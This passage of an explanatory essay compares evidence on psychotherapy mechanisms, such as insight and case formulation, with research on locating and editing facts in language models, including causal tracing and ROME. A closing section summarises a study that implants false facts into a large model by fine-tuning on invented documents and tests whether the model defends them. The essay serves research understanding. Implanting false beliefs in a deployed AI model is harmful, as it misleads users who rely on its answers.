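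Høglend and Hagtvet (2019) reanalysed the trial in *Change Mechanisms in Psychotherapy* and added a second mediator alongside insight: tolerance for affects, roughly the ability to notice and bear one's feelings. Both mediators helped explain the benefit in patients with poorer relationship histories. Part of the effect of insight was mediated by tolerance for affects. Understanding a pattern may have made the feelings in it easier to bear, which may in turn have improved the patient's life.

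The subtitle calls both changes "necessary". This fits the old clinical view that merely intellectual insight achieves little, but the claim is stronger than the data support. To show that a change is necessary, researchers would have to prevent it and find that patients no longer improved. Høglend and Hagtvet instead compared several statistical models of one trial. Their statement that they could rule out some alternative pathways "with some confidence" is more modest and more accurate.

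### A second trial, with teenagers

*The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* (Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues, 2021), by much of the same research community, repeated the experiment with depressed Norwegians aged 16 to 18. Twelve therapists offered each patient 28 sessions of psychoanalytic therapy, with or without discussion of the patient's relationship to the therapist. The researchers estimated that they needed 100 patients but had 69, who attended about 18 sessions on average.

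Again, the two groups did not differ significantly on the primary outcome, the scales of psychological functioning. They differed on depression, but only after treatment ended. Average scores on a clinician-rated scale were 12.8 with transference work and 11.9 without it at the end of treatment, but 7.1 and 12.3 a year later. Patients' own ratings of their depression showed a similar pattern.

There are reasons to doubt this delayed benefit, although it fits the idea that insight takes time to work. Ulberg and colleagues found a significant advantage when they compared the groups from week 12 onwards, but they chose that starting point after looking at a plot of the results. Only 43 patients had a clinician's depression rating at the last follow-up.

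The benefit also differed between the two trials. In the adult trial it appeared in functioning, and only for patients with poorer relationship histories, while in the teenage trial it appeared in depression for the group as a whole. Neither trial found an average benefit on its primary outcome measures.

### Treatments that leave insight out

In *Insight vs. Desensitization in Psychotherapy* (1966), the psychologist Gordon Paul compared insight-oriented therapy with systematic desensitization, which does not seek insight. He recruited students on a public speaking course who were very anxious about giving speeches. In desensitization, a student relaxes deeply and imagines a series of increasingly frightening scenes, moving on only when the current one no longer causes fear. In the insight-oriented therapy, therapists used their usual methods to help students understand the origins of their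 anxiety.

A third group received an attention placebo. These students took a dummy pill described as a tranquillizer and did a dull listening task that they were told would train them to handle stress. Five experienced therapists, who all favoured insight in their own practice, treated students in all three groups for five sessions each. Paul measured anxiety with questionnaires, pulse and sweating, and observers' counts of visible signs such as trembling during a test speech.

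| Group | Students | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic desensitization | 15 | 100% |
| Insight-oriented therapy | 15 | 47% |
| Attention placebo | 15 | 47% |
| No treatment | 29 | 17% |

The advantage of desensitization is much too large to attribute to chance, and the therapists' preferences should have worked against it. Insight therapy did better than no treatment but no better than a placebo pill and a friendly professional, so attention and hope may explain all of its benefit. With only 15 students in each group, though, Paul could have missed a real difference between insight and placebo. Five sessions is also very little time for insight therapy, and fear of public speaking is a narrow problem. The experiment is good evidence that people can lose such a fear without exploring its origins, but much weaker evidence about patients with long-standing relationship difficulties.

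Depression is a broader test. Cognitive therapists had assumed that patients recover because they learn to recognize and correct the thinking that keeps them depressed. Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996), in *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression*, took the treatment apart to check. They randomly assigned 150 depressed outpatients to one of three versions:

- behavioural activation alone, in which the therapist helps the patient take up rewarding activities again and stop avoiding things
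- behavioural activation plus work on automatic negative thoughts
- full cognitive therapy, which also looks for the core beliefs behind those thoughts

Jacobson and colleagues found no evidence that the full treatment worked better than either shorter version, at the end of therapy or six months later, even though the therapists favoured it. Behavioural activation also changed patients' negative thinking as much as the full treatment did. A patient who starts seeing friends again may stop believing that nobody likes her, even if no therapist has questioned the belief. If the researchers had studied only full cognitive therapy, they could easily have concluded that the change in thinking caused the recovery.

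With about 50 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect only moderate or large differences. The much larger COBRA trial (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) compared behavioural activation with CBT in 440 depressed adults in England. It tested whether behavioural activation, the simpler treatment, was at most slightly worse. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than 1.9 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire would be too small to matter.

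A year after entering the trial, participants in both groups had an average score of 8.4. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.5, so any real disadvantage of behavioural activation is probably below the limit. The result is more impressive because junior mental health workers delivered the behavioural activation, while trained psychotherapists delivered the CBT. COBRA had no untreated group, so it couldn't measure how much either treatment added to natural recovery.

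However, neither depression trial tested insight as psychodynamic therapists understand it. A person can challenge a thought without understanding where it came from. A man who thinks "my manager ignored me because I'm useless" can check the evidence, notice that she ignored everyone that day, and drop the thought without learning why he so readily expects contempt. Full cognitive therapy comes closer when it works on core beliefs, and Zilcha-Mano and colleagues see some similarity between that work and psychodynamic interpretation. But a patient can still identify and revise a core belief without tracing its history.

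Behavioural activation also involves some understanding. Patients record what they do and how they feel, and may discover that staying in bed makes them feel worse, which then keeps them in bed. They learn what maintains their depression, though not how it began. The two trials show that depressed patients can do about as well without direct work on their thoughts, but not that they can do as well without any understanding.

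### What equal outcomes can hide

Psychodynamic therapists can object that most of these trials were too short and measured the wrong things. A depression questionnaire covers sleep, appetite and mood over the past two weeks, but not whether the patient still chooses partners who reject her. If insight mainly changes patterns like this, and only slowly, then counting symptoms after a few months won't capture most of its value.

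This is a fair objection to Paul's experiment and, to a lesser extent, to the depression trials. It is weaker against FEST, which Høglend's group designed around the outcomes that dynamic therapists care about. Treatment lasted a year, the primary measures focused more on relationships than on symptoms, and follow-up continued for three years. Patients kept improving after therapy ended, as the theory predicts, but the improvement was about equal with and without transference interpretations. Since both groups were in a therapy that sought insight, that therapy may still have contributed to the later gains. The gains may also reflect the ordinary recovery of people who had entered treatment at a bad time.

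The other reply, from Høglend and colleagues, is that two treatments can have the same average effect and still work through different ingredients in different patients. They are responding to a common argument that specific techniques hardly matter, because studies comparing established psychotherapies usually find similar average outcomes. In the IMPACT trial, for example, which Ulberg and colleagues describe as the largest of psychotherapy for depressed young people, short psychoanalytic therapy, CBT and a brief psychosocial intervention were equally effective.

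They are right about the logic. Suppose half of all patients would improve by 6 points in insight therapy but only 2 in behavioural therapy, and the reverse is true for the other half. Both treatments would average 4 points, so a trial would find no difference. But a clinic that could tell the two kinds of patient apart could raise the average to 6 points by giving each patient the treatment that works better for them.

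Two treatments can also tie even if insight helps every patient. In the mediation formula, c = c' + ab, c is now the difference in outcome between the treatments, ab is the part due to insight, and c' is the rest. If insight therapy adds 3 points to each patient's outcome through insight but takes away 3 because it leaves less time for practising new behaviour, ab is 3, c' is −3 and c is zero.

But c is also zero if insight does nothing and both treatments work because the patient has regular meetings with someone she trusts. Equal outcomes are therefore not evidence for or against insight as a mechanism. A health service choosing a treatment for depression has little reason to settle this question, because it can offer behavioural activation at lower cost and expect similar results on average. But anyone who claims that patients get better because of insight needs more evidence than insight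 therapy working about as well as its rivals.

The Norwegian subgroup result is the most promising evidence of this kind, and it would not be hard to test again. Researchers would recruit only patients with poor relationship histories, predict in advance that transference interpretations will help them, and measure insight and functioning every few weeks. They would need about 110 such patients, compared with the 44 in FEST, to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one Høglend and colleagues reported, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

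## Does a therapist's explanation of the individual case improve treatment?

A therapist can understand what drives a patient's problem even if the patient never does, and can use that understanding to choose a treatment, much as an engineer chooses a repair for one faulty model. If this understanding is useful, patients should do better when therapists plan treatment around a case formulation (a hypothesis about the individual patient's problems) than when they follow a standard manual for the diagnosis.

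### From a case formulation to a treatment plan

Suppose a woman has panic attacks in supermarkets, and her therapist asks her to go through the latest one moment by moment. Her heart sped up in the queue, she thought she was starting to have a heart attack, and the fear made her heart beat even faster. She left and felt better outside. Her husband now does the shopping. The therapist combines her account with psychological theory and suspects that the attacks continue because she mistakes a harmless sensation for a dangerous one and escapes before she can find out that nothing terrible would have happened.

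The treatment follows from this hypothesis. She runs on the spot in the therapist's office until her heart pounds, and notices that it slows by itself. Then she joins the longest queue in the supermarket and stays in it. If she had instead been afraid of vomiting in front of strangers, running on the spot would have taught her little, and the therapist would have needed a different exercise.

Many therapists regard explaining the individual case as essential. In their editorial for *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (2021), Strunk and colleagues describe the need to tailor treatment to the patient as part of the premise of CBT.

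### Patients who received someone else's plan

Schulte and colleagues tested the value of individual analysis in a 1992 German trial. They randomly assigned 120 patients with a phobia and no other diagnosis to one of three treatments. Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham (2023) summarize the trial in their meta-analysis, *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions*.

| Group | How therapists chose the techniques | Patients left after drop-out |
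|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same exposure-based behaviour therapy for everyone | 30 |
| Tailored | An analysis of the patient's own problem | 33 |
| Yoked | The plan made for a patient in the tailored group | 34 |

The study's design is unusually good because it includes a yoked group, whose patients received plans as varied as those in the tailored group but based on an explanation of someone else's phobia. If the explanations mattered, the tailored group should have done better than the yoked group.

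Patients in the standard group had the best outcomes, and the differences between the groups were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Nye and colleagues report no advantage for patients treated according to their own analysis over those treated according to another patient's. A likely reason is that the standard treatment guaranteed exposure. *The German Guidelines for the treatment of anxiety disorders* call exposure crucial in therapy for phobias, and a therapist who is free to choose may use less of it.

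Nye and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high, partly because 23 patients dropped out and partly because of how the researchers measured outcomes. Standard treatment for phobias also leaves little room for improvement. *Active Imaginal*, a paper on dog phobia, reports that 76% of patients responded to behavioural treatment in controlled studies of specific phobias. If the standard group did that well, a trial with 30 patients per group could reliably detect a benefit of tailoring only if nearly every patient in the tailored group responded. That could explain finding no difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the tailored group did worse.

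Schulte (1996) later concluded, in *Tailor-Made and Standardized Therapy*, that a diagnosis is enough to choose the treatment for at least some disorders. He thought therapists still need to know the individual patient to turn general rules into concrete exercises and to secure the patient's cooperation. In the panic example, a manual can prescribe exposure to feared sensations, but the therapist has to find out which sensations the woman fears.

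*A typology of useful evidence* describes an experiment on claustrophobia by Öst and colleagues that gave a different result. The researchers put patients in a small space and identified some who mainly avoided it and others who mainly reacted with a racing pulse. They randomly assigned patients of each type to exposure or relaxation training. As predicted, exposure worked better for the avoiders and relaxation for those with a racing pulse. Information about the individual helped here, but it came from a simple measurement that sorted patients into two types, which is much less than a full case formulation.

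### Later trials and what the meta-analyses combine

Of the later trials, a Swedish study of depressed patients by Vernmark and colleagues (2010) comes closest to testing case formulation. Therapists wrote CBT emails based on an individual formulation to 29 patients, while 27 others worked through a standard self-help programme with guidance. The patients who received tailored emails did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

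In other trials, researchers tailored treatment by choosing modules or chapters to fit a patient's symptoms, which requires less explanation of the individual case. Berger and colleagues (2014) found almost no difference between tailored and standard online treatment for anxiety, with 44 patients in each group. Moritz and colleagues (2016) gave people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms either a whole self-help book or only the chapters that matched their answers to a questionnaire, and found no difference. Coates and colleagues (2018) found no difference between targeted and standard CBT in 379 people dependent on alcohol.

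Nye and colleagues nevertheless found an average advantage for personalized treatment of 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.39) across nine trials with 5,134 patients. The average was 0.37 for treatments tailored to the individual. These results probably don't directly support case formulation, because none of the nine trials appears to have tested it. Judging by the numbers of patients, neither Schulte's trial nor Vernmark's was among them.

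The figure of 0.37 also looks like an error. Judging by the patient numbers, it seems to average four trials, which are Berger's, Coates's, one by Johansson and colleagues on depression, and one by Lutz and colleagues on software that advises therapists. The effect was about 0 in Berger's trial, 0.23 in Johansson's and 0.28 in Lutz's, so the average can be 0.37 only if Coates's trial was counted as having an effect of about 0.85. Coates and colleagues reported no significant difference, and with 379 patients they would almost certainly have detected one that large.

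The overall average of 0.22 would contain the same error. When Nye and colleagues left out trials with a high risk of bias, including Coates's, the average fell to 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). This is the better estimate, and it means that a randomly chosen patient from the personalized group would do better than one from the standard group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if personalizing made no difference.

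Even this small benefit comes mostly from trials that matched patients to a type or intensity of treatment. The only trial that Nye and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias (Delgadillo et al., 2022) included 951 patients in British primary care. A statistical model used facts about each patient to predict whether they needed low-intensity or high-intensity CBT, but it did not explain what kept them depressed. Of the patients assigned to treatment this way, 52.3% improved reliably, compared with 45.1% in stepped care, where patients usually start with a low-intensity treatment and move up if it fails.

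Lutz and colleagues' result is less certain. Patients improved more over the first ten sessions when their therapists followed the software's recommendation, but the therapists chose whether to follow it and may have done so more often with patients who were easier to treat.

Tailoring has a somewhat better record with young people. In 2012, Weisz and colleagues compared standard CBT with MATCH, a modular treatment. Clinicians began with the modules for the child's most important problem and changed the order if something got in the way, such as a second disorder or a stressful event. Li, Gleeson and colleagues report in *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* (2024) that MATCH did better at the end of treatment but no better two years later. The children may have recovered sooner with MATCH, which is worthwhile even if the others caught up.

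Li and colleagues also combined seven studies of adolescents and found an average advantage for personalized treatment of 0.21 (0.02 to 0.39). This result is not fully independent of the adult one, because their Bayesian analysis combined the adolescent data with a prior assumption about the likely effect, which they based on the adult figure of 0.22. With more neutral assumptions, the estimate changed little, but its range included zero.

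### How far clinicians agree about the same case

A therapist's explanation of a case can improve treatment only if it is roughly right. If two clinicians study the same patient and give conflicting explanations, at least one is wrong. Researchers can therefore learn something about accuracy by measuring how often clinicians agree, even without knowing the true explanation.

In 1966 Seitz described a group of six psychoanalysts who spent three years formulating the same cases and agreed on very few of them. Flinn, Braham and das Nair (2014), in *How reliable are case formulations?*, reviewed 18 studies and found agreement ranging from almost none to nearly perfect. Clinicians generally agreed more about visible problems than about the mechanisms behind them. In a study of psychosis by Dudley and colleagues (2010), average agreement was 92% for overt behaviour but lower for the patient's core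 beliefs and assumptions.

Two studies by Persons and colleagues measured how well clinicians agreed about underlying mechanisms, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one, the figures for single clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.70, depending on the mechanism. Averaging five clinicians' ratings raised the range to 0.27 to 0.92. Averaging cancels out individual errors, but most patients have only one therapist.

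Spencer (2024) extended the review to 32 studies in a doctoral thesis, *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, and found an equally wide range. In one study, clinicians experienced with psychosis matched only 22% of an expert's formulation. Better data do not necessarily produce agreement. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 research teams recommended treatment targets from the same patient's daily records. The teams analysed the records differently, and gave different reasons even when they chose the same target.

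Some psychologists are less worried by this. Flinn and colleagues cite Butler, who argues that there is no single correct way to formulate a case and that different formulations may be equally valuable. This is plausible if the formulations lead to similar treatment. One therapist may say that the woman in the supermarket fears death and another that she fears losing control, and both may send her back to the queue. The treatment then depends little on which explanation the therapist chose, so such cases don't show whether a more accurate explanation works better.

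Spencer also found a tentative sign, in a trial of CBT for psychosis, that patients benefited less if therapists explored long-term formulations too early in treatment. These formulations trace a problem back through the patient's life. The international experts Spencer surveyed preferred simple formulations that focus on what keeps the problem going.

### General knowledge and individual explanation

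The standard treatments in these trials already contain a theory of what maintains the disorder, so the trials do not compare treatment based on understanding with treatment that lacks it. Telch, Cobb and Lancaster (2014), in *Treatment of Anxiety*, list the goals that different kinds of exposure therapy share, including ending the behaviour that keeps anxiety going and correcting mistaken judgements of danger. Both goals fit the woman in the supermarket, although the treatment was not designed for her case.

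General knowledge about a disorder may be valuable even if individual explanations add little. Researchers can test a general theory on hundreds of patients and discard it if the treatment fails, whereas a therapist can test an individual explanation only on the patient it describes. Flinn and colleagues cite Wilson, who compared formulation with clinical judgement and warned that it "can be all too fallible".

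A simple calculation shows when an individual explanation is worth acting on. Let s be the chance that a patient improves with standard treatment. Let r be the chance with a tailored plan if the explanation is right, w the chance if it is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. Tailoring is better on average only if

pr + (1 − p)w > s, which means p > (s − w)/(r − w)

For a phobia, s might be 0.76, as in the controlled studies. If a correct explanation raised the chance to 0.90 and a wrong one lowered it to 0.50, the therapist would have to be right at least 65% of the time. Given how often clinicians disagree, many would probably fall short. But if standard treatment helped only 40% of patients with some other problem, and a correct explanation raised this to 60% while a wrong one lowered it to 30%, being right one time in three would be enough.

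### Complex cases and failed treatments

Defenders of case formulation can therefore reply that Schulte's trial tested it on the patients who had least to gain from it. Those patients had only a phobia, but many patients have several problems at once, and no single manual covers them all.

A 2012 trial by Johansson and colleagues gives this reply some support. It compared tailored with standard online CBT in 73 depressed Swedes, many of whom also had an anxiety disorder. Tailoring made no significant difference overall or among the less severely depressed. The more severely depressed, who also had more additional disorders, did better with the tailored version, by 0.51 standard deviations after treatment and 0.69 a year later. This subgroup was small, and Nye and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high. The tailored version also included chapters on patients' other symptoms, so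 these patients may have benefited because it covered more of their problems, not because anyone had explained how the problems were connected.

It is also reasonable to formulate a case after standard treatment has failed, because the therapist then has less to lose by departing from it. A German clinic described in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* follows roughly this order. Patients first have 20 largely standard sessions of exposure therapy and then individually tailored CBT, which may continue the exposure or address other disorders.

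However, none of the 17 trials that Nye and colleagues reviewed specifically recruited patients whom standard treatment had failed. A failed treatment also doesn't prove that a patient needs a new explanation. Earlier exposure therapy had failed the Norwegian patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but a more concentrated form of the same treatment then helped them. To find out whether a case formulation would help such patients more, researchers could randomly assign them to a tailored plan, another patient's plan or a second, more intensive course of standard treatment.

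## Does locating a fact inside a model show where to edit it?

An engineer who wants to correct one fact in a language model has a choice much like the therapist's. She can find where the model stores that fact and edit it there, or she can apply the same standard edit to every fact. The first approach seems better, and Zhang and colleagues still describe localization as the foundation for changing a model's behaviour. Researchers can test whether localization helps by editing the same fact at different layers of identical copies of a model and seeing which edit works best.

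### Tracing one fact through a model

The best-known way to locate a fact is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to study how models recall facts. The idea is to make the model lose a fact and then see which internal state brings it back. Take the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with invented probabilities:

1. Researchers give the model the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save all its activations. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%.
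2. They run the same text again but add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about. The probability of "Paris" falls to 1%.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token they put back the activation they saved in step 1. The probability of "Paris" rises to 46%.
4. They repeat step 3 for every other layer and token, which gives them a map of the activations that matter most.

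The activation in step 3 recovered 45 of the 89 percentage points that the noise had removed, so its tracing effect is about one half.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. As expected, activations just before the answer had a strong effect. Surprisingly, so did a group in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example), where the model has just finished reading the name. Restoring the activation there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points.

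At this second site, the feed-forward networks seemed to matter most. Restoring their output alone recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then held these networks in their noisy state and found that restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. They proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

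A tracing map shows which activations carry the answer, but to correct the fact permanently, an engineer also needs some theory of how the weights produce those activations.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on the theory that a feed-forward network works like a memory. Its first half turns the subject into a vector k, the key. Its second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce the value, Wk, which the network adds to the running vector. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the engineer needs a new matrix that turns the tower's key into a value meaning "Rome" and changes the values for other subjects as little as possible.

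She obtains k by averaging the network's activations over short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". She then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome" without changing its general idea of what the Eiffel Tower is. The new matrix follows from a formula:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value she wants and the one the model currently computes. The matrix C summarizes the keys found in ordinary text and steers the change away from directions that many other subjects share.

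As an example with two-number vectors, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The key for the Eiffel Tower is k = (1, 0). The value (1, 0) means Paris and (0, 1) means Rome, so changing the tower's location from Paris to Rome requires v = (0, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to W gives a matrix W' with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This edit can also change the values returned for other landmarks.

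| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome |
| Arc de Triomphe | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), mostly Paris | (0, 1.4), Rome |

The Colosseum's key is orthogonal to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit doesn't change the Colosseum's value. The Arc de Triomphe's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit also changes the Arc's stored location to Rome. For any key q, the edit changes the value by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, where (C⁻¹k)ᵀq measures the overlap. Real keys have thousands of entries, so the keys of two unrelated subjects may hardly overlap, but editing one subject risks changing similar ones.

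The formula also shifts every row of the matrix along the same direction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, describes how to use this regularity to identify the edited layer, and how to work out from the altered weights what kind of fact the edit changed.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. They inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether the model still gave the correct answer for similar subjects.

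| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning often spread the new answer to the wrong subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems. For example, when the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, ordinary fine-tuning also made the model say that Robert Millikan, another physicist, studied the human mind, while ROME did not change Millikan's field.

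These results are impressive for such a small change to the model, but the tests were fairly easy to pass. The model only had to assign "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", and the tests did not cover consequences of the edit, such as which river a visitor to the tower would see. The fine-tuning baseline was also weak, because it trained one layer on a single new statement. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. They noted that an edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city needs a second edit to name it as that city's landmark.

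### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly the locations causal tracing had identified. This agreement persuaded them that they understood where and how the model stored facts. But the averages could agree even if tracing a particular fact didn't help in editing it.

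In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect across the layers and then edited the fact at nine of them. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, if the new answer is "Rome" and an edit raises its probability from 20% to 80%, the edit achieves 60 of the 80 possible percentage points and scores 0.75.

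Hase and colleagues found that edits did not score higher when the tracing effect at the edited layer was larger. They should have, if it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

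The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because ROME did worse at the last layer. Tracing still added little on reworded prompts, where success varied more. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

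A tracing map might help with other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, which may depend more on the fact's location than overriding it does. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on five editing problems: ROME, a successor called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, limited fine-tuning of one layer, and limited fine-tuning of five layers.

| Problem | What the edit should achieve | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
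|---|---|---|
| Error injection | The model answers "Rome" | 0.2 percentage points |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | "Paris" becomes less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | "Paris" becomes more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | The model answers "Paris" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use but closely resembles the tracing procedure. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

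The researchers also considered whether facts might be so spread out that any layer contains part of each one. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the results were nearly the same. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero. These results concern simple facts in two fairly small models, so they may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

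Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so an edit at layer 6 may add enough "Rome" to outweigh the "Paris" that comes from later layers. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left testing this explanation to future work. If it is right, a tracing map can accurately show where the model carries the information without showing where an edit would work best.

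### What tracing did contribute

Engineers still learned something useful about models in general from causal tracing. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. Tracing also led researchers to focus on the feed-forward networks, but attention layers sometimes had large tracing effects too, and researchers needed editing experiments to find out that the feed-forward networks were the better target. Averaged tracing results were also used to choose the layer that ROME usually edits in GPT-J.

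This resembles the evidence on case formulation. Tracing each fact before editing it is like analysing each patient before choosing a treatment, and always editing layer 6 is like following a standard manual. In both cases, most of the benefit seems to come from general knowledge about the problem, and an individual explanation adds little, though probably for different reasons. Clinicians often disagree about what maintains a patient's problem, so many of their individual explanations are probably wrong, whereas a tracing map may be accurate and still not improve the edit.

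Some engineers already edit models without first locating each fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, applied ROME at a software library's default layer, so it did not need causal tracing.

The theory that feed-forward networks act as memories has a better claim to have improved editing, because ROME's formula depends on it and outperformed fine-tuning a single layer. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count editing methods based on this theory among the clearest cases of an interpretability finding leading to a specific, well-tested action, which they define as a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. By that standard, the theory has made a difference to editing, but knowing where a particular fact lies has so far made very little. Even so, Orgad and colleagues describe targeted repairs of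 this kind as "not yet fully practical".

### Finding the lookup instead of the answer

A better way of locating facts might still help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that causal tracing is wrong to rank parts of a model by their effect on the final answer. A model that completes "LeBron James plays the sport of" seems to work in two stages. Feed-forward networks in certain layers first add "basketball" to the vector for the name. Later components extract this information and turn it into an answer. Editing the later components may change the model's answer but leave "basketball" in the vector, so a different kind of question can still bring it out.

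To find the first stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They looked for the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, since the model must be adding the information there. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they first identified the components that write the answer and then traced back to the feed-forward networks that supply those components.

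They then fine-tuned only the lookup networks to give new answers, such as the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they instead fine-tuned the parts that causal tracing selected, randomly chosen parts, all the feed-forward networks, or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random edits each covered the same number of weights. The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each.

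The lookup edits held up best. Models edited this way were less likely to return to their old answers when the researchers switched the test from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions. In a second test, the researchers retrained an edited model on the true answers for half of the changed facts, then checked the other half. If the old knowledge is still in the model, retraining it on some facts may bring back the rest. The rest came back more slowly or not at all after lookup edits, which also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

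These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit changes the answer. Editing almost any layer can apparently do that. The location seems to matter more if the change has to survive a new question format or further training, and it likely matters for unlearning too. Guo and colleagues also use strong baselines, including edits to randomly chosen feed-forward networks. An advantage over those edits can't come merely from editing the right kind of component.

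However, the method takes more work than causal tracing. The researchers had to analyse each dataset by hand, and their probes worked only because the athletes played one of three sports. Many facts also share the mechanism they found, so their success is further evidence that general knowledge of how a model works helps with editing. It doesn't show that an engineer needs to locate each fact separately.

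### Do edited facts behave like real knowledge?

Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will set her oven differently and expect bakeries to spend more on burn cream. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models make such inferences or only repeat the new fact. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-J. Some were plausible recent events, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

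They compared three methods:

- a prompt written to convince the model of the fact
- AlphaEdit, a more recent method that, like ROME, edits selected weights
- fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true

The last method doesn't require anyone to know where the model stores baking temperatures. But the researchers had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and tag the invented documents, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

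To see whether an implanted fact had spread to related tasks, the researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the models directly by telling a model that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, or having a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

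AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without its consequences, and what it implanted did not hold up when challenged. Prompted models applied the fact but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents usually applied the fact and defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

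This is bad news for engineers who hope to correct a model's knowledge by changing a few weights, but it isn't a clean test of whether location matters. The documents gave the model far more information than AlphaEdit received, including many of the consequences the researchers later asked about. AlphaEdit also works with single sentences, so the researchers had to split each detailed story into separate claims. They found that the variety of the documents was an important reason fine-tuning worked so well. A fairer test would train only the lookup networks on the same 40,000 documents and compare the result with training the whole model. If both worked equally well, the location would add nothing beyond what better training examples could supply.

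### Facts spread over many neurons

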